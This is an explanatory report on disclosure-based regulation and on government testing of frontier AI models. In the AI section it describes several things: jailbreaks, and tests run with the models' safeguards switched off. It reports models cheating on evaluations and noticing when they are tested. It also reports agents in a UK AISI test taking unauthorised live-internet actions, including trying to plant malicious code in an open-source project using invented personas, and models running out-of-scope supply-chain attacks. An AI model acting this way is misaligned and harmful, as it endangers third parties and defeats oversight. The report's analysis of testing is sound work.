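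Publicity might change which workplaces get inspected, for instance by prompting more employees to complain, so Johnson repeated the analysis using only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. The result barely changed. The effect disappeared when he replaced the real threshold with arbitrary ones, and it was also absent among workplaces in other sectors, even nearby ones.

Disclosure also appears to have reduced serious accidents. OSHA must inspect after a death or after an accident that puts three or more workers in hospital, so these inspections give a rough count of serious accidents. In the draft, groups of workplaces near a fine just above the threshold had 47% fewer of these inspections over three years than groups near a fine just below it. This is one of the few direct estimates of disclosure's effect on outcomes. It is less certain than the result for violations, because serious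 accidents are rare and the estimate is only just statistically significant.

Johnson's most quoted figure is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release, up from "at least 40" in the 2017 draft. Most of the difference comes from the larger area counted. The draft counted neighbouring workplaces within 5 kilometres, where about 20 inspections followed each press release, and estimated that publicity improved compliance at least twice as much as an inspection would. The published version extends the distance to 50 kilometres. Johnson told the magazine Safety+Health that about 311 inspections of similar workplaces took place within that distance over three years, and that violations there fell by 30%. An earlier study had found that an inspection cuts later violations at the same workplace by 48%. Multiplying 311 by 30 and dividing by 48 gives 194, which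 is close to the published figure, and rounding may account for the gap.

The figure of 210 therefore depends on the assumed effect of an inspection. The draft gives a range of 28% to 48%, and using 28% would raise the figure to about 333. The calculation also counts a press release's effect on neighbouring workplaces, but counts an inspection's effect only on the workplace inspected. If managers also hear about ordinary inspections nearby, the figure is too high. OSHA also cannot replace inspections with press releases, because inspectors must find violations before it can publicise them.

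The estimated effect on violations is uncertain. In one analysis in the online appendix to *Regulation by Shaming*, the drop at the threshold is 0.43 violations with a standard error of 0.25, slightly short of conventional statistical significance. The estimates for each period up to three years all point in the same direction, but most are imprecise. That publicity had a large effect is a safer conclusion than the specific figure of 73%.

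Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many things affect workplace safety for anyone to credit a press release. Comparing employers just above and just below the threshold for a press release largely addresses this objection, because those other things should be about the same in both groups. He argued more persuasively that an employer with a hundred minor violations and a $5,000 fine would not get a press release, even if its workplace was more dangerous than one with a single expensive violation.

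Union pressure explains the neighbours' improvement better than the possibility that they learned from the press release which rules OSHA was enforcing. If that were the reason, they should have improved most on the violations it described, but Johnson found that other violations fell at least as much. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the published paper, reports that workplaces improved where unions were strong but not where they were weak. Workers with bargaining power can use alarming news about a nearby factory to demand changes at their own. In a later presentation, Johnson (2022) reported that the effect was also larger in places with robust local newspapers to carry the news.

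### When customers cannot leave

Households usually cannot choose which company supplies their tap water, but a 1996 US law still made suppliers report to their customers each year on contaminants and violations. Larger suppliers had to mail the report to every customer. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), by Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead, found that larger suppliers in Massachusetts had fewer violations as a result, including fewer of the serious ones that threaten health.

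This suggests that disclosure can work even when customers can't switch suppliers. Angry customers can still complain to the supplier, the regulator or local politicians, and managers may want to avoid that. The study measured violations, though, not illness. Suppliers also take many of the water samples themselves, so some of the recorded improvement could come from how and when they sample.

Investors can also put pressure on companies. Since 2010, US law has required mining companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records were already on a government website, so the law revealed no new facts but put existing ones in front of people who had not been looking for them. In a 2017 paper, *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*,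 Hans Christensen and colleagues compared the affected mines with mines whose owners did not file such reports. Safety citations and injuries fell in the affected mines. Output per worker also fell, which suggests that the companies gave up some output for safety. Share prices and investment funds' holdings reacted to the disclosures, so the most likely explanation is that investors had become more aware of safety.

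### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery. The states wanted to help patients find good surgeons and to push bad ones to improve.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 patients a year. Ninety have a 1% risk of dying and the other ten, who are much sicker, have a 20% risk, so the expected death rate is 2.9%. If the surgeon turns away the ten sickest, the rate falls to 1%, although the surgeon is no better at surgery. The states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were. But a surgeon who examines a patient knows things that the statisticians do not, and can still turn away patients who seem sicker than the adjustment accounts for.

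David Dranove and colleagues looked for this in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) by comparing the two states with others that did not publish report cards. Surgery shifted towards healthier patients, and sicker patients ended up with worse health and higher costs. Although patients became better matched to hospitals, Dranove and his colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

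Something similar could happen with AI. If a regulator published how often each chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a developer could lower its rate by making the chatbot refuse to answer seriously ill people, even though they most need help.

Many other schemes had little effect in either direction. Ho and colleagues cite research finding that report cards on nursing homes made patients only minimally more likely to choose better homes. Grades given to schools affected house prices until people saw how much the grades varied from year to year. Jin and Leslie mention a study that found no effect on the quality of child care when agencies gave parents free information about it. The well-known successes are therefore not typical of disclosure.

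### Who should choose the inspector

All these schemes depend on somebody measuring the firm honestly. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required certain industrial plants to have outside auditors measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Suppose the legal limit is 150 units and the auditor measures 180. Reporting 180 gets the plant into trouble and will probably lose the auditor the contract, while reporting 145 gets the auditor hired again next year. Even auditors who would rather be honest may report false readings, because otherwise they lose clients to auditors who do.

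Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative with the regulator, and reported the results in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They divided plants at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers changed three things for two years:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not shop around.
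- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so no auditor's income depended on pleasing the plant.
- They sent independent technicians to re-measure a random sample of the readings, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accuracy.

Technicians also measured pollution at plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare auditors' reports with actual emissions. Those auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, although the real pollution was often well above it. Auditors under the new system reported much more truthfully and passed plants that were breaking the rules far less often. The plants they audited then cut their pollution.

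This experiment is the best available evidence on who should choose and pay an inspector. The researchers assigned the treatment at random, so an unrelated event, such as the egg ranch outbreak, is unlikely to explain the result. They checked the auditors' figures against independent measurements, which Jin and Leslie could not do with the restaurant scores. They also measured the effect on the auditors' honesty and, in turn, on the plants' emissions.

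The Gujarat experiment has two main limits. First, the changes were made largely as a package, so the experiment doesn't show precisely how much each contributed. An AI regulator that adopted only the central pool, for example, might get much less improvement than Gujarat did. Second, the auditors' reports went to a regulator that could punish plants, including by shutting them down. If nobody had been able to act on the truthful reports, the plants would have had much less reason to clean up.

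### What the successes had in common

| Scheme | What outsiders received | Who measured | Who could put pressure on the firm | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades, Los Angeles | One letter in the window | County inspectors | Diners | Sales and scores; effect on health unknown |
| Press releases on unsafe workplaces, US | A named employer and a fine | Federal inspectors | Workers, especially with unions | Fewer violations nearby, probably fewer serious accidents |
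| Water reports, Massachusetts | A yearly report by post | Largely the suppliers | Customers, regulators, local politicians | Fewer violations |
| Mine-safety records, US | Figures in financial reports | Federal inspectors | Investors, regulators | Fewer citations and injuries; lower output per worker |
| Surgeons' report cards, New York and Pennsylvania | Death rates | State agencies, using hospital data | Patients and their doctors | Sicker patients did worse |
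| Reformed pollution audits, Gujarat | Audit reports, for the regulator only | Auditors assigned at random | The regulator | More honest reports, less pollution |

The schemes that worked shared most of four features: a simple measure that firms could not easily improve by other means, an audience that saw it repeatedly while making decisions, someone who could punish a bad result, and a measurer who did not depend on the firm. None of these features guarantees success. The surgeons' report cards had a simple measure and a fairly independent measurer, but failed because surgeons could choose their patients. Not every feature is necessary either, since disclosure worked for water even though customers had no choice of supplier. The schemes are too few and too different from one another to show how much each feature matters.

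Frontier AI has no simple, common measure of safety. In restaurants, cockroaches clearly make a kitchen worse, and every inspector in Los Angeles deducted the same three points for them. Leslie doubted that restaurant grading would carry over to complicated services. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that if somebody graded US health insurers, customers would want different things from them, and the insurers might try to raise their grades even if the grading used the wrong criteria. A letter grade for AI models would have both problems. It would also create a threshold like the score of 90, putting companies and testers under pressure to find the last point needed to reach it. Facts about the company would be easier to grade, such as whether it ran every test it had promised before release.

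AI customers also choose repeatedly, at least in principle. They open a chatbot every day and can cancel a subscription every month, so a warning shown inside the product might work as the alerts on Yelp did. But diners use a hygiene grade to protect themselves, whereas the worst harms from AI would mostly fall on people other than the user. For these harms, the better comparison is with pollution in Gujarat, where the regulator was responsible for the results and customers played little part.

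Credible sanctions are easier to find, though it is unclear whether companies expect governments or investors to use them often enough. OSHA's experience suggests that a company's own staff can also put pressure on it. AI researchers are hard to replace, so they could bargain over safety even without a union. Johnson's results make that plausible but do not show it, because he studied mostly construction sites and factories, where the workers were the ones in danger.

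Frontier AI only partly meets the condition of having an independent measurer. Government institutes and outside groups test models, but developers still have a large say in who gets access and on what terms, which is closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one. Assigning testers at random would also be harder with only a handful of companies and few expert testers. Those small numbers would not make it harder to pay testers from a central pool or to carry out surprise re-checks.

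It will also be harder to find out whether disclosure makes AI safer. Johnson had thousands of inspections to study, and Duflo and colleagues had hundreds of plants. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they watch each other so closely that a rule for one may change what the others do. The worst harms are rare or have never happened. Los Angeles had more than 300 hospital admissions a year for foodborne illness, and economists still could not establish whether the grade cards had reduced them. For AI, researchers will mostly have to measure what companies do and infer how much harm that prevents.

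## How governments test AI models

Government testers can rarely examine an AI model without its developer's consent, whereas county inspectors in Los Angeles scored restaurants whether or not the owners wanted them to. In the UK and the US, government testers examine unreleased models because the developers have agreed to let them, and the developers have a large say in what the testers see.

### Who does the testing

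The British government set up UK AISI after hosting an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is a research organisation, not a regulator, and it neither approves nor bans models, as Eastern Eye explains. Companies give it access to their models under voluntary agreements, according to Shepparton News. UK AISI reported in May 2024 that it had more than 30 technical researchers.

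The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two reasons for the government to test models itself. Developers' safety research followed no common standard, and some tests require secret knowledge that only governments have. For example, if a model describes how to make a nerve agent, the people best able to judge whether the instructions would work may be government scientists who cannot share what they know with the company.

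The American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies who give feedback on its work. By October 2026 the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions an executive order directing agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

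CAISI's independence is in some doubt. In November 2026 PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story, reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a weaker source because it is an aggregator's version of the same news, adds that the centre has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director, and has stopped publishing its regular assessments. The pollution auditors in Gujarat became more honest once they stopped depending on the plants they inspected, but a government tester that is independent of the companies may still depend on politicians who would prefer a particular result.

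Unlike either institute, the European Commission can evaluate a model without the developer's consent. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to do this for general-purpose models when the documents it has requested are not enough to show whether a company is obeying the law, or when it wants to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. The office can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. A company that refuses risks a fine. The Commission has only been able to enforce the Act against developers of these models since 2 August 2026, so the best evidence on how government testing works still comes from voluntary testing.

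When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download and run the model, so any government can test it without asking the developer. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of one such model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

### From the agreement to the published result

Testing a closed model starts with an agreement with its developer. CAISI announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST said CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the government's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies the earlier agreements as those with OpenAI and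 Anthropic. UK AISI has its own partnerships, including one with Microsoft that it also announced on 5 May 2026.

The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release, including in classified settings. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST's announcement does not list the evaluations, so readers can tell roughly how much testing goes on, but not what the testers found or how thorough they were.

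A second American arrangement covers cyber capability. An executive order of June 2026 told security agencies to build a classified benchmark and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to those models before they first go to selected partners. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not take money from AI developers, should check the assessments.

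Once there is an agreement, the developer and the testers have to settle what the testers will receive. Suppose a tester asks a model for a dangerous recipe and the model refuses. The model may be unable to produce the recipe, or it may be able to but have been trained to refuse. In the second case, somebody who finds a way around the refusal or steals the model could obtain the recipe. Testers therefore need a version without the usual safeguards to learn what the model can do, and a version with them to learn whether the safeguards work.

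| What the testers receive | What they can find out | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | What an ordinary user can get the model to do | Abilities that the safeguards conceal |
| An early version with safeguards | Whether the planned safeguards hold | Changes the developer makes before release |
| A version with safeguards reduced or removed | What the model is able to do | How well the safeguards would stop a real user |
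| Internal documents and conversations with staff | How the system works and where to look for weaknesses | Anything the developer leaves out |

NIST says developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. UK AISI can switch off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests about hacking. A single project can involve several kinds of access. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online, to understand how the system was built. CAISI's staff then attacked the version OpenAI had released.

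Outside evaluators often get limited access, technical information and time. With better access, they are less likely to overlook a dangerous ability or to report a danger that another part of the system would have prevented.

Even thirty days can be too short for testing, because the tests are slow. In one of UK AISI's 2026 cyber tests, the median attempt by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Testers can run many attempts at once, but if the first batch reveals a fault in the set-up, they have to fix it and start again.

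A single test before release gives a result for one version of a model on one date, and the developer may keep changing the model. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) suggests that a more sophisticated approach would test at intervals throughout a model's life, whenever the risk is likely to have grown.

After testing a model, government testers tell the developer what they found. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* presents this as part of the institute's purpose, since companies can use the findings to strengthen their safeguards and decide about releases. There is good reason to share the findings privately, because a public description of an unfixed weakness would help attackers.

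The public learns less, and often later. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, an undated article, counted only two detailed published evaluations, although the institute had tested 22 unnamed models. Anonymous results show how the industry is doing, but nobody can use them to choose between companies or to embarrass the worst one. UK AISI has since named the models in many of its publications, but it still does not always publish in time for a release. It tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but posted its findings about the model's unsanctioned attacks on 28 September 2026, more than three weeks after OpenAI published the system card.

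The US government has been more secretive. On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it had not disclosed the document, the measures testers would use or when companies would start. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later reported that the document was still unpublished. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but it is harder to see why the government should withhold which subjects the tests cover or what happens after a bad result.

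### What the tests measure

The simplest tests are lists of questions. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. The questions cover knowledge that people could use for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a molecule. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67%. The models also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private to keep them out of developers' training data.

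A high score on chemistry questions shows that a model knows some chemistry, but a person following its advice still has to do the laboratory work. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* therefore describes studies of how much more a malicious person could do with a model than without one. A simple version would give one group of beginners a chatbot and another group only a search engine, and set both the same harmless laboratory task. If 30% of the first group and 28% of the second succeeded, the chatbot would have made little difference, even if it had scored well on the questions.

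By late 2025 UK AISI was reporting worrying results from both kinds of test. The DSIT release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AI systems were outperforming researchers with PhDs on tests of biology and chemistry knowledge. It also says that the systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they once couldn't have done, which is more direct evidence of danger.

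Cyber tests are easier to make realistic, because a simulated computer can run the same software as a real one. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to find and use a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Each exercise tests a few skills in isolation. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines, where the model has to combine many steps into a complete attack, and an early mistake can make the later steps fail.

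Testers who red-team safeguards act as users trying to get forbidden help. UK AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so a pass or fail would not distinguish good safeguards from bad ones. The institute also measures how long its experts need to break the safeguards. For certain kinds of malicious request, that time rose by a factor of about 40, from minutes to several hours, between two models released six months apart. This is a large improvement, although several hours of work would not deter a determined attacker.

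The last type of test checks whether a model misbehaves without being asked to. Testers give an AI agent a task and limits on how it may complete it, then read the record of its actions to see whether it stayed within those limits. Related tests check for abilities that a model would need to evade human control. On UK AISI's tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to make working copies of itself, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These figures don't measure how often models would try to copy themselves. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and they may then behave better than usual, or worse if they conclude that nothing around them is real. Their behavior in a test is therefore an uncertain guide to their behavior elsewhere.

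### Why failing a test proves less than passing one

A model that passes a test of dangerous abilities, for example by breaking into a simulated network, has shown that it can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound on the model's capabilities. A model that fails might still succeed on another attempt, or with different tools, different instructions or more time.

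Some of the uncertainty in test results comes from chance. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing an attack each time it tries. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so testers who stop after ten attempts could easily report that the model cannot complete the attack. An attacker who made 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

More attempts would solve that problem, but they would not help if the testers were using the model badly. Better tools, clearer instructions or a larger budget of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) might turn consistent failure into success. In one set of cyber tasks, UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models with old ones. Attackers have no reason to keep to this limit, and the institute acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber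 capability advancing?* that it understates what the models can do.

Human testers have the same difficulty when they attack a product. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought neither was useful to an attacker. After more analysis, its team built an attack that worked about half the time. If the project had ended a little earlier, CAISI might have reported that the flaws were harmless.

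A pass also needs interpretation. Real systems may be harder to attack than the ones in the test, and the model may have succeeded by a route that the testers did not intend. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer through a mistake in the test has shown some skill, but perhaps not the one the testers set out to measure. Someone has to read the records of the test to work out what a pass means.

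If government testers find no dangerous ability in a model, the company can truthfully say so, but the model may still have one. The company's claim is more useful if it also says how many attempts the testers made, which version they used, and whether they had removed the safeguards.

### A simulated attack on a company

UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network. Completing it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and an explicit instruction to attack it, and must plan and carry out the steps by itself.

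In April 2026 the institute published its results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed the whole attack in three of them, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

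The average number of steps is useful because counting only complete attacks gives the same score, zero, to a model that fails at the second step and one that fails at the thirty-first. Based on the published figures, Mythos Preview's seven unsuccessful attempts reached about 18 steps on average, further than Opus 4.6's typical attempt. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving as it approached the token limit, and the institute expected it to do better with a higher limit.

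The simulated company was an easy target because no staff or software actively defended it, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms in a real network. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but declined to say whether the model could defeat a well-defended one.

Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates a network that includes industrial equipment. The institute warned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial ones. A few weeks later, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed Cooling Tower in three out of ten attempts.

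| Model | Complete attacks on The Last Ones, out of ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 |

The models made too few attempts for the differences to mean much. Two models that each succeeded 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of comparisons this size. So the table alone does not show that the newer Mythos Preview was better at this attack than GPT-5.5, but it does show that, by spring 2026, two companies had models that could complete the attack without human help. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower also shows why testing one version may not be enough, even though both versions had the same public name.

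Meanwhile, the institute's shorter cyber tasks were becoming too easy. In February 2026 it had estimated that the length of tasks models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the limit on tokens, so they could not show how much more it could do.

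UK AISI spent five months building a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no planted route for the model to find. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, the institute reported in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* that it had tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attempt cost $168.

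These results are more consistent than the earlier ones, so luck is not a serious explanation. But Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the researchers had intended. The models still had to find their own way to the goal, but the test does not show that they could have got in from outside. The network was also small, with no security team responding to the attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped to review the design, called the result a significant step up. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, it also warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

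### When the models went beyond the test

In all of those tests, the models attacked what the testers had told them to attack. In a July 2026 test by UK AISI, however, AI agents took actions on the live internet that nobody had authorised. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says this happened in ten of 122 runs, and that some of the actions were directed at real people and organisations. UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them. It had deliberately given the models internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

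The institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used open-source project and invented people to argue for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. The institute has found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm, but it admits that several came close.

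The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of the institute's systems, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Nobody had been watching the evaluation itself in real time. UK AISI accepts that its choices helped to cause the incident. It had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve by the permitted route. Agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had what they needed, so the mistake is only a partial explanation.

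Mythos 5 went beyond its limits in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). These percentages do not show how often either model would do this in other circumstances, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The institute is also unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world. The incident does show that agents can go beyond their limits without anyone asking them to.

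The institute published an account of its own failure, which is unusual for a testing body. It told GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, before publishing, and planned an independent review by METR. It also promised to monitor evaluations as they run and to grant internet access only for a specific reason. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off. In the US, CAISI and two security agencies later issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. One is to confirm that an agent is contained before it resumes work.

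Simulations let testers study this behaviour without putting strangers at risk. In September, UK AISI reported on a simulation in which models could attack imitation software projects outside the scope of their task. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra still completed attacks occasionally after the institute rewrote the instructions to state exactly what was in scope. Unlike the older models, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval.

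OpenAI's classifiers for blocking such activity were off, so 29.2% is not an estimate of what the public product does. The institute thinks the main weakness of the result is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation. After reading the records and comparing them with earlier incidents, the institute thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

UK AISI found it valuable to use information from past incidents when assessing how models behave, and believes it could do so on a much larger scale. This method is less useful for failures that no earlier model has shown, and the institute describes finding those as an urgent and unsolved technical problem.

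## What government testing has changed, and what it cannot force

When government testers find a weakness in a model, its developer decides what to do about it. The best public record of those decisions dates from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described flaws that CAISI and UK AISI had found in their products.

### Fixes that companies credit to government testers

The two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI's attack combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, in which planted text makes an agent obey somebody other than its user. According to OpenAI, CAISI reported the attack immediately and the company fixed the flaws within one business day. People were already using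 the product by then, so the test protected them but came too late to affect the release.

UK AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025, through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI says some led to engineering fixes, and others to changes in policy enforcement or further training of its classifiers. OpenAI also reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, developing an attack that got past the whole system took sophisticated techniques and triggered many alerts, so OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before they succeeded.

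Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its own classifiers. Government testers found they could get past an early version by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched the weakness. Another attack disguised harmful conversations so well that Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards instead of blocking only that one attack. A redesign like this should also stop related attacks that nobody has tried yet. Anthropic does not say how many weaknesses the testers found or how long the fixes took, so its speed can't be compared with OpenAI's.

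Governments have also helped to build safeguards. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, to develop a classifier to detect nuclear misuse. The company has deployed it on conversations with Claude and says that early data suggest it works well.

The government announcements confirm these accounts only in outline. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI's work led to concrete security improvements, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the details. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same. The companies therefore supply nearly everything the public knows about what was wrong and how they fixed it. Neither government announcement mentions a retest of the repaired products.

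The companies also chose which stories to tell, and they had little reason to publicize warnings they ignored. Other testers might have found some of the flaws without government help, since OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing. Still, one repair came within one business day of CAISI's report, which is hard to explain unless the report prompted it. The evidence that government testing changed what the companies did is therefore fairly convincing. Nobody knows whether those changes prevented any harm, because nobody knows whether an attacker would have found the same flaws.

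In August 2026, UK AISI told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the limits of the institute's July cyber test. OpenAI responded in a post on outside cyber evaluations, promising clearer procedures for reporting and escalating incidents. Those procedures may make testing safer, but they would not change the models.

### Delaying or withholding a model

A company loses little by fixing a flaw in a day, but it can lose months of sales and a lead over its rivals by postponing a release. A delay would therefore be stronger evidence that government testing influences developers. None of the accounts above describes a release that a company postponed or cancelled because of a government test, and two prominent interruptions in 2026 had other causes.

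In June 2026 the White House used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline. The administration blamed a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that Amazon had told it about. It also complained that Amodei had not taken the problem seriously enough. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #173*, the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to fix insecure code, and two other models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, easily found the same weaknesses. If Mowshowitz is right, the government took a model off the market for an ability that other models shared, which a test comparing several models could have revealed beforehand.

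Then in November Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend). *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), posted on Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts other outlets' articles, reports Amodei's statement that no safety or security incident had triggered the delay. The delay was therefore a voluntary precaution. Public pressure may have contributed to it, but it is not evidence that a government test can delay a model.

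### How Britain's testers lost access

Government testers rely on voluntary agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who described the US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as memoranda of understanding (MOUs), which organisations often use to cooperate without a binding contract.

In September 2026 it became clear that UK AISI also needed the goodwill of the US government. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), Politico first reported the request and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior US official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. That concern is reasonable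 for models that can find weaknesses in software, but it doesn't explain why the two governments couldn't test at the same time.

Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, offering it only to selected American organisations. On 22 September it released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the White House's request covered these models too. UK AISI could still examine a model once it was on sale, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that the institute would then miss the stage when a company can change the safeguards before launch. The institute had done much of its 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic at that stage.

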